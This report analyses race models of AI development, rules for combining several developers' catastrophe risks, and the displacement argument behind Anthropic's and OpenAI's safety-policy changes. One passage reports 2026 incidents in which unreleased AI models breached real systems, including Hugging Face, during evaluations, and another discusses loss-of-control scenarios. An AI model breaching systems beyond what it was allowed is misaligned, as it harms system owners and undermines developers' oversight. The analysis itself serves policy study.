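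The difference from the earlier numerical example comes mainly from how each model treats total risk. In that example, a firm's carelessness can cause doom only if that firm wins. With ten firms, it usually doesn't win, so each firm has less to lose from being careless. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone whether it wins or not. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches an intermediate result, in which each extra lab makes slowing down harder to justify but research does not necessarily increase with the number of labs.

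### Pacing against a rising safety threshold

The players in these models choose their level of safety once. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing together with the threshold. Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

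exp(α*A* − β*B*), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress increases its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at the rate β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave out other losses and note that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about the harm to society.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, above which they face a constant hazard λ. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β but they face the hazard. If both pace, they are safe but their profits grow at only *g*(α − β). With a discount rate *r*, racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) per unit of current profit, and pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Pacing is therefore better for both if λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

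This is the lower of two cutoffs that divide the possible hazards into three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

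A high hazard ends racing because it gives a leader at the threshold a reason to slow down, even if the rival behind it will always race. As long as the leader stays ahead, it alone decides whether capability exceeds the threshold, so its restraint makes both firms safe. If it paces for a short time, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the hazard λ. The leader therefore gains from a brief slowdown when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

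For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.6, the cutoffs are 8% and 20% a year. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.8, they fall to 4% and 10%. The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so the coordination problem would vanish if firms did not hurt each other's profits. When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard with a constant one that would make racing equally valuable.

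In *Strategic Preemption*, nations keep racing even when the danger is greater, because restraint does not protect them. They prefer a slim chance of survival as the first mover to certain doom as the follower. Whether this result applies to AI depends on whether the leading developer's restraint keeps the world safe, and for how long.

For the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a leader with a small advantage slows to the speed of the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then also moves at that speed, both firms are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader is safe only temporarily and loses its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

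Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm's capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys it. A longer lag lets a firm that breaks away build a larger lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. A restriction that delays the release of models but allows secret development could weaken mutual restraint.

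### Developers who imitate each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned more, rather than calculating the consequences of every choice as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Pairs of developers drawn from a population race through *W* rounds of development. Each round brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a much larger prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed *v*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. A third type starts safely and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. Monitors may also catch an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing in that round.

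When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits of each round. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they finish *v* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

For safety to spread by imitation, the risk must be much higher, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against opponents of whom half are safe and half unsafe, a safe developer gets an average of a quarter of the prize. An unsafe one gets three quarters, adjusted for its speed and the chance of a setback. Safety does better if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than a third, or

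*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe and regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the highest average payoff, so regulation does harm by delaying benefits to avoid a risk worth taking.

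Han and colleagues say their results hold when more than two teams race. If the comparison gives equal weight to each possible number of unsafe opponents, the upper boundary for *N* teams becomes 1 − 1/(*vNH*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. At *v* = 1.5, the upper boundary rises from 78% for two teams to 88% for three and 94% for five. The lower boundary does not change, so extra developers widen the range of risks in which regulation is needed.

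In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, and safe developers and those who copy their opponent's last move take over. Some risk-taking would then benefit the developers, and the policy problem may be too much caution. Regulators therefore need to know how long the race will last, but AI experts disagree widely about this.

The claim that regulation can do harm depends on who suffers the setback. In the main version of the model, only the unsafe developer does. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks shared among the participants and get the same zones. They measure welfare as the average payoff among developers, which excludes everyone else. Accepting a 33% chance of failure may be reasonable for a new product but would be a very poor standard for a disaster that also harms the public.

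### Races that luck helps decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the 2013 model's choices and payoffs, but let two states compete in a race whose outcome depends partly on luck. A state whose score is higher by *z* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mz*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* = 5, a score advantage of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning. With *m* = 20, it gives 98%. The 2013 model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

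Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain of what a bomb would require. The United States sharply increased its spending and later conducted the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of decisiveness, because the war also became more urgent in those years.

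Luck also softens the harm from weakening a leader. The following figures are calculated from the model for public information and an enmity of 1:

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, *m* = 5 | Chance of disaster, 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 60% |
| 0 | 60% | 100% |

A restriction that cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.4 raises risk by 10 percentage points rather than 20. When the states are tied, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*em*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. If *m* is 2 or less, they can be perfectly safe even when tied.

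Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the danger. If the winner's safety has a weight of γ and the loser's has a weight of 1 − γ, safety in the no-information case is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*),

unless it is already at its maximum. With *e* = 1 and equal weights, a safety level of 0.8 falls to 0.4. With *e* = 0.5 it falls only to 0.6. Precautions have become a public good. A state pays for its own in lost speed, while its rival shares the protection, so each provides less.

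### Removing, weakening or adding a developer

The models give different answers when a restriction changes who is in the race:

| Model | Remove a careful developer | Weaken or restrain one | Add a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 model | Depends on the lead that remains | Raises risk if the lead becomes too small | Usually raises risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Lowers risk if the others take over its resources | Rivals slow down if the commitment is credible | Raises risk, but a cautious public entrant can lower it |
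| Polborn | Raises risk unless only one developer remains | Can make an unrestrained rival more careful | Lowers risk once there are two |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Can end mutual pacing | Lasting benefit only if the rival also paces | No answer, since there are two firms |
| Han and colleagues | Makes it easier for safety to spread | An unsafe rival wins a short race | Makes it harder for safety to spread |
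| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Leaves one state and no race | Can raise risk, but less than in the 2013 model | No answer, since there are two states |

Some of these entries are derived from the models' formulas and are not results reported in the papers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if a restriction permanently freezes one firm's capability, the other firm's profits grow at the rate α if it races and *g*α if it paces, so it paces only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. With the values used above, two firms could pace together at a hazard of 15%, but a firm left alone would race. When both firms pace, each firm's restraint also saves the other some profit it would otherwise lose, but a firm without an active rival gets nothing in exchange for slowing down.

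Restraining one of two developers can lower the risk of catastrophe in Polborn's model. With π = 0.1 and *a* = 3, if a rule holds one developer to half the power that both would otherwise choose, the unrestrained developer also reduces its power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7% to 4.9%. The unrestrained developer already beats the weaker one 76% of the time, so it gains less from extra power. With three or more developers, those outside the rule would still be competing with each other.

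A restriction that lets a trailing rival catch up with the leader could remove the rival's reason to hold back a risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state waits to deploy such a technology until it has caught up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or that the trailing state is weak.

Most of these models share the 2013 model's assumption that all developers have the same preferences, so they cannot represent an inherently careless developer. Developers differ in safety only because of their position in the race or the strategy they happen to copy. Polborn lets players value the prize differently, but they still end up with the same level of restraint, so the safety differential *k* is 1.

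Assuming that developers are identical can also make a complete transfer of capability look harmless. In the example with 10 units of resources, closing one of three firms and giving all its resources to the other two, a displacement fraction of 1, lowers the chance of doom from 25% to 22%. Risk falls because there are fewer competitors and the remaining two are inherently as careful as the one that closed. If they were less careful, the same transfer could raise the risk.

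## Weakest-link and share-weighted accounts of total risk

How much such a transfer raises the danger depends partly on how the separate risks of several developers combine into one total. Suppose each developer *i* has a share *sᵢ* of the world's dangerous AI capability and a risk *rᵢ* of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. People in the debate combine these numbers in four ways, often without saying which one they have in mind:

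- Weakest-link: total risk is the largest *rᵢ*, the risk at the most dangerous developer.
- Share-weighted: total risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by share, or *s₁r₁* + *s₂r₂* + …
- Summed-hazard: each developer adds its own chance of catastrophe. The world escapes only if every developer avoids one, so total risk is 1 − (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*)…
- Winner's-risk: only the developer that finishes first can cause the catastrophe, as in the 2013 model, so total risk is that developer's *r*.

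If developers A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of the capability and risks of 1%, 2% and 10%, the weakest-link total is 10%, which is C's risk. The share-weighted total is 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0, or 2.2%. Under the summed-hazard rule, the chance that none of the risks occurs is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 87.3%, so the total is 12.7%. The winner's-risk total is 1% if A is certain to finish first. If each developer's chance of finishing first equals its share of capability, the winner's-risk total is 2.2%, the same as the share-weighted total.

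Much of the gap between 2.2% and 12.7% arises because each developer's risk figure is defined differently in the two calculations. In the share-weighted sum, C's 10% is the risk the world would face if everyone built AI the way C does. C has a tenth of the capability, so it contributes a tenth of that risk, or 1.0%. In the weakest-link and summed-hazard totals, 10% is C's own chance of causing a catastrophe at its present size. Putting the share-weighted contributions of 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.0% into the summed-hazard formula also gives 2.2%. So two people who disagree about the total may be disagreeing about whether a developer's risk grows with its size.

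The gap between 10% and 12.7% arises because the summed-hazard formula treats the developers' failures as independent. If the failures all have the same cause, so that C fails whenever A or B does, the total risk is exactly 10%, the weakest-link figure. Polborn's model has this structure because all its players face the same unknown threshold. Real developers use similar training methods but different safeguards, so their combined risk probably lies between the two figures.

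### Dikes, computer systems and the unilateralist's curse

The weakest-link idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) imagines a circular island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its coast. The lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected, because the sea that comes in over it floods everyone. The paper contrasts this with goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and with "best-shot" goods that depend only on the greatest effort, such as defense by several batteries against one incoming missile.

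People usually contribute too little to a public good because they can rely on others to contribute. On Anarchia they can't, since a neighbour's high dike does not make up for a low one. Building higher than the lowest of the neighbours' dikes also adds no protection. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is much smaller in this case, as long as the citizens have similar means and reasons to want protection.

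Hal Varian (2004) applied the same distinctions to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If reliability depends on the weakest link, the participant with the least to gain from effort, relative to its cost, sets the level for everyone. If reliability depends on total effort, the participant with the most to gain makes all the effort and the others free-ride. Adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable and a total-effort system more reliable. For AI, the weakest-link result would mean that governments should focus on the least motivated developer, and that stricter standards for a developer that is already careful would achieve nothing.

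Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. They all want the best for the world, but they may misjudge whether the action would help. The action happens if even one of them thinks it would help. One of the paper's examples is a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery.

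If publishing would be harmful and each of five scientists has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten scientists it is 65%. One person is enough to cause the harm, as in the weakest-link account, and each additional person adds to the danger, as in the summed-hazard account, even though nobody is careless or hostile. If one of the five scientists leaves the choice to the others, the chance falls from 41% to 34%. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group. If the five scientists voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance of publication would be less than 1%.

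### Moving capability to the least careful developer

If a restriction on A moves 20 percentage points of share from A to C, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The share-weighted total rises to 0.4% + 0.6% + 3.0% = 4.0%, nearly twice what it was, while the weakest-link total stays at 10%. Similarly, if the owner of the lowest dike on Anarchia takes over some of a neighbour's coast, the flooding does not change, because the sea was already coming in over that dike.

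The table compares this transfer with a case in which A closes altogether and B and C stay exactly as they were.

| Rule | At the start | 20 points move from A to C | A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share-weighted | 2.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Summed-hazard | 12.7% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| Winner's-risk, most capable developer wins | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Winner's-risk, chance of winning equals share | 2.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

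The share-weighted figure in the last column is misleading. The average has risen only because it no longer includes the safest developer. Total risk is the average multiplied by the remaining capability, which is 40% of the original, so it falls from 2.2% to 1.6%. The winner's-risk figures don't need this correction, because some developer still finishes first.

If each developer's risk is fixed, A's restraint neither lowers nor raises total risk under the weakest-link account. That account supports the displacement argument only if extra capability makes the least careful developer more dangerous. If C's risk rises in proportion to its share, the transfer triples that risk to 30%. The weakest-link total rises with it, and the summed-hazard total rises to about 32%.

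More capable models can do more damage, so it is plausible that C's risk would increase somewhat with its capability. But the risk could also grow more slowly than capability, or even fall. In the 2013 model, a developer that pulls far enough ahead has room to take more precautions, and in practice a richer company can hire more safety staff. Someone who argues from the weakest link therefore needs evidence beyond C's current record to show how C would behave if it were stronger.

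### Which rule fits which harm

The weakest-link account fits best when anyone can download and misuse a model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards on other models won't matter. The developer's market share hardly matters either, since that person needs only one copy.

But only models capable enough to help count as links. Suppose that A's and B's models could help make such a weapon and C's could not. For this harm, C's risk is zero and the weakest-link total is B's 2%. If a restriction on A moves enough money and talent to C to make its models capable enough, the total rises to 10%. The weakest-link account supports the displacement argument most strongly in this case. The damage could also be permanent, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

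Developers' policies use thresholds of this kind. A model reaches the first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer guard against both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned). Without such security, a careful developer's model could become the most dangerous one in circulation, because a thief could run it without safeguards.

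The share-weighted account applies to accidents in ordinary use. If AI agents have a small chance of wiping a hospital's records each time someone uses one, the expected number of such accidents is each product's number of uses times its chance per use, added up over all products. This equals the share-weighted average risk per use multiplied by total use. A restriction can reduce the expected number of accidents even if some customers switch to a less safe product, provided that enough others stop using such agents or use them less.

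Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer's authority, could fit either the winner's-risk account or the summed-hazard account. The winner's-risk account is right if the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system either causes the disaster or prevents anyone else from causing it later. If a second developer can still lose control of its own system six months later, each developer's risk adds to the total, as in the summed-hazard account.

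Incidents in 2026 look more like the summed-hazard case. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Neither company had won the race, and both had published safety frameworks. Each laboratory that tests such models seems to add some danger, although these breaches were far from catastrophic. Their similarity also suggests a common cause, which would bring the combined risk closer to the weakest-link figure.

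A single restriction can therefore reduce one harm and increase another. If A withdraws a popular agent, hospitals may have fewer accidents, but the revenue C gains brings its models closer to being useful for weapons.

### Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge

Until 2026, Anthropic had a unilateral policy that, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed at each level to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

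Anthropic's reason in the policy is a version of the displacement argument. Its earlier commitment covered the absolute risk from its own models, whatever other developers did, but it now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

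The quoted phrase sounds like the weakest-link account. That account supports the conclusion only if the least careful developer gains something from the pause, such as customers, staff or a better chance of finishing first. Anthropic does not estimate how much that developer would gain.

If Anthropic's safety research makes other companies' models safer, a pause that ended this research could raise the risks from those models even if no capability shifted to those companies. But Anthropic could pause building stronger models and continue the research. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a developer that leaves the race could spend more of its resources on safety research, though it would have to work from behind the frontier. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

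In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons:

- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
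- Governments have come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

None of these reasons depends on what rivals would do during a pause. The third reason would apply even to a company with no competitors, because a promise to pause until it met an impossible standard would commit it to stopping for good. That is a good reason to change the standard or ask governments for help, but it does not show that stopping would make the world more dangerous.

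Anthropic still has some commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the central case in the displacement argument, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead. In that case, Anthropic relies on its own judgement and on the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do.

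That judgement may include what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. The argument's strength depends on the rule for combining developers' risks. In the three-developer example, A's marginal risk is zero under the weakest-link rule, because C would be just as dangerous without A. Under the summed-hazard rule, removing A lowers the total by 0.9 percentage points, almost all of A's own 1%.

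Every developer can also use the weakest-link version to justify continuing. If two developers each carry a 10% risk, either can correctly say that stopping alone would leave the total at 10%, although the risk would vanish if both stopped. Anthropic has some protection against abusing this argument, since it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. These requirements make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't settle how Anthropic should combine risks.

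Some critics object mainly to the broken promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The question matters for total risk if care spreads between companies, as Amodei believes. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. All four rules take each developer's risk as given, so they leave out this influence. If Anthropic's pledge helped persuade its rivals, it reduced total risk by more than its effect on Anthropic's own risk, and dropping it may raise total risk by more than the marginal analysis suggests.

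### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI had already written a similar exception into the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Rodriguez cites as an example of carelessness spreading. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Once it has rigorously confirmed this, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if:

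- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that such a rival could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse of a widely available model, where the weakest-link account fits best. If people can already get help with a weapon from someone else's model, OpenAI's refusals protect fewer potential victims.

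Under the weakest-link account, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival would be enough on its own. Suppose A invokes such a clause because of C and lets its own risk rise from 1% to 5%. A is still safer than C, so the weakest-link total stays at 10%. But the summed-hazard total rises from 12.7% to 16.2%, and the share-weighted total more than doubles, from 2.2% to 4.6%. Under those two accounts, preventing an increase in overall risk therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's first condition, which a company under commercial pressure would have to apply to itself.

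If several developers had such clauses, they could all lower their standards toward those of the least careful developer. If A and B both let their risks rise almost to C's 10%, the summed-hazard total would approach 27%, although A and B could each still claim to be safer than C.

OpenAI's documents also describe the trigger differently. The framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, while *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the framework, mentions only a release. Release is what matters for misuse by the public. An unreleased system can still escape its developer's control, but that danger gives OpenAI no reason to weaken its own safeguards when a rival's are poor, because a second poorly controlled system adds a second chance of disaster.

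In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework and applying tougher safeguards, according to Free Press Journal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. So less careful rivals have not stopped OpenAI from restraining itself, at least for limited periods.

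### Critics of a pause and their opponents

Some critics expect a pause to create new developers as well as strengthen existing ones. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an online conversation with antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, who thinks research on new capabilities needs little computing power or investment. Few outsiders attempt it commercially, antra says, because they expect the leading companies to get there first. If regulators held those companies back, antra expects the work would scatter to grey and black markets, and doubts that anyone could regulate the training of new models for more than three or four years without defections.

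This argument is strongest under the summed-hazard account. If A closes and three new laboratories replace it, each with the same 1% risk as A, total risk rises from 12.7% to 14.4%. Under the weakest-link account, the same change doesn't affect total risk. But the newcomers would probably be less careful than A, especially if the researchers who leave to join them are the ones who most dislike safety rules. Antra explains how displacement could raise total risk but doesn't measure how much research would move or how dangerous it would be.

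The campaign group PauseAI accepts much of this. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* warns that a pause in one country could let a worse actor build the first AI of human-level generality, and might be worse than no pause at all. It therefore calls for an international treaty with strong enforcement, including economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention. So PauseAI and its critics largely agree about one-sided restrictions but disagree about whether a common rule is possible.

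PauseAI thinks a pause is enforceable because governments can track sales of the specialised chips that AI training requires. It expects that groups other than states would need at least a decade longer than the large technology companies to gather enough resources in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that casts doubt on this, from Ho and colleagues (2024), that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a group with 1% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. Only a group with less than about 1/33,000 of the leader's computing power would need more than a decade, which allows 15 halvings. However, algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

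Concern about rivals can also lead governments to drop existing safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even to protect national security. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so the lead a country gains by deregulating will not last, while the dangerous capabilities spread to its adversaries.

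Rapid spread weakens the case for racing, but it also weakens one-sided restrictions, because rivals only months behind can soon supply what the restricted developer holds back. Abiri's point about misuse is stronger: when the leader's methods and models spread quickly, the leader partly determines how capable the least careful developer is. Security and release limits at the leading company can then reduce total risk even on a weakest-link account.

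### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that if humanity can survive only by slowing AI development considerably, then refusing ever to slow down amounts to a plan to die. This argument supports having the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith favors more confidently than any particular restriction.

He also disputes the idea that rivals must always race. In his example, a country puts the probability of human extinction from superintelligent AI at 50% if it builds the system itself, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the country has a reason to rush too, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Both racing and mutual caution can then be equilibria, as in the earlier two-team example with a 60% chance of disaster.

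Whether a country should race can depend on how the risks are combined. Carlsmith notes that if two rushed projects could fail separately, going slowly may be the only rational choice. Suppose a country values survival under its own leadership at 1, survival under its rival's at 0.6, joint survival at 0.8 and extinction at 0. If rushed, its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.4 chance. If the rival rushes, staying out is worth 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Under the winner's-risk account, joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 0.37, so joining is better. Under the summed-hazard account with independent failures, both systems have to be safe, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Joining is then worth at most 0.2, so staying out is better. If the rival holds back, going slowly is worth 0.72 under either account, compared with 0.5 for rushing.

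A player reasons this way only if it recognises the danger. Carlsmith warns that a player that does not believe in the danger may rush whatever the others do, and would not want a joint slowdown either. That player is the least careful developer in the displacement argument, and promises of cooperation from the others would not change its behaviour.

Carlsmith also describes several ways in which restraint can backfire:

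- It can concentrate power, especially if one country or a single international project has to enforce it. This is his greatest concern.
- Democracies can lose ground to authoritarian states, which might then use AI to gain lasting dominance.
- Poorly designed restrictions can cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.
- Progress that builds up during a pause can arrive all at once when the pause ends.
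- Delay prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, that safe superintelligence might reduce.

He attaches numbers to the last of these. Assuming a background risk of existential catastrophe of 0.1% a year and an individual risk of death of 0.75% a year, he estimates that a fully effective pause is worth continuing as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for the first few years. But a pause that binds only careful developers may reduce total risk by much less than it reduces the risk from those developers, and under a strict weakest-link account it doesn't reduce total risk at all, while the background danger continues.

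Capability can leak even under an agreement between rival states. Inspectors might need to see the leading country's methods to approve further development safely. If some of them passed what they learned to another government, it could use the information in a secret programme, and the pause could not last as long. An agreement that stopped all development would avoid this problem but offer no way to resume.

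Carlsmith distinguishes between a single developer "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". A developer that burns a lead slows down and spends its advantage on safety without falling behind, which gives careless rivals little chance to take over. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead is an example of burning a lead. A developer that drops out accepts that others will pass it and continue to create the risk it wanted to avoid.

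A developer may still have reasons to drop out. Dropping out may slightly reduce the pressure on others to race, and the developer may want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It may also refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will do so anyway. None of the four rules can count that last reason for or against a restriction, because they measure the chance of a catastrophe, not who is responsible for it.

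## How much displacement makes a restriction harmful

Anyone who judges a restriction by its effect on the chance of catastrophe can calculate how much displacement makes it harmful from the terms defined earlier. The formulas and figures below are this report's own arithmetic, except those credited to a source.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction binds developer A but not developer B, and that the two developers' hazards add up, as in the summed-hazard account.

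1. A gives up *x* units of capability, each carrying a risk of *a*. This removes *ax* of risk.
2. A fraction *d* of that capability, or *dx* units, reappears at B.
3. Each of those units carries a risk of *ka*, so B adds *kadx*.
4. Total risk therefore changes by *kadx* − *ax*, which equals *ax*(*dk* − 1).

The restriction is harmful when *dk* is greater than 1, so the break-even displacement is 1/*k*. The last two columns of the table give the change in total risk as a percentage of the risk removed at A.

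| Safety differential (*k*) | Break-even displacement | Change if 10% reappears | Change if 30% reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −90% | −70% |
| 2 | 50% | −80% | −40% |
| 5 | 20% | −50% | +50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | +200% |

Neither *a* nor *x* affects the break-even point. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is should still agree on whether a restriction helps, provided they agree on *d* and *k*. The absolute danger affects only how much the restriction helps or harms.

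A restriction lowers risk by *ax* at best, but raises it by 9*ax* if all the capability reappears at a developer with *k* = 10. This asymmetry matters when *k* is uncertain. Suppose 20% of the capability reappears and *k* is equally likely to be 2 or 10. Risk falls by 0.6*ax* if *k* is 2 and rises by *ax* if *k* is 10, an average rise of 0.2*ax*. Averaging the two break-even points, 50% and 10%, would give 30% and wrongly suggest that the restriction is safe. The restriction raises risk on average if the average of *dk* exceeds 1, and that average is higher still if the most careless developers are also the quickest to pick up what others give up.

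Capability can also move to several developers at once. In that case, the restriction is harmful if the developers' values of *d* × *k* add up to more than 1. If 20% goes to a rival as careful as A (*k* = 1) and 10% to one with *k* = 6, the sum is 0.8 and total risk falls.

The condition is exact for hazards, but for probabilities over a long period it is a good approximation only when the risks are small. If A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and B independently has a 50% chance, the break-even displacement at *k* = 5 is about 11% rather than 20%. A's restraint achieves less because half the time B would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

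### Child seats on aircraft

Aviation regulators have made a similar calculation. In the United States, parents may hold a child under two on their lap during a flight. Requiring a safety seat would mean buying another ticket, so some families would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

In *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), the Federal Aviation Administration assumed that a third of families would switch to driving for trips of up to 500 miles, falling to 5% for trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. It estimated that 14% of families would switch overall, causing 72 deaths over ten years in the hope of saving one infant. At that ratio of deaths to switching families, the rule would cause as many deaths as it prevented if about 0.2% of families switched.

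The pediatrician Thomas Newman and his colleagues calculated what share of families would have to switch to driving for the rule to cause as many deaths as it prevented, rather than guessing how many would switch. According to UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003), this break-even point was between 5% and 10%, depending on the length of the trip. They credited the rule with saving about four lives in ten years, which explains a factor of four in the gap between the two estimates. The rest of the gap comes from the number of people who would die if every family drove, which is 40 to 80 by their figures and about 500 by the FAA's.

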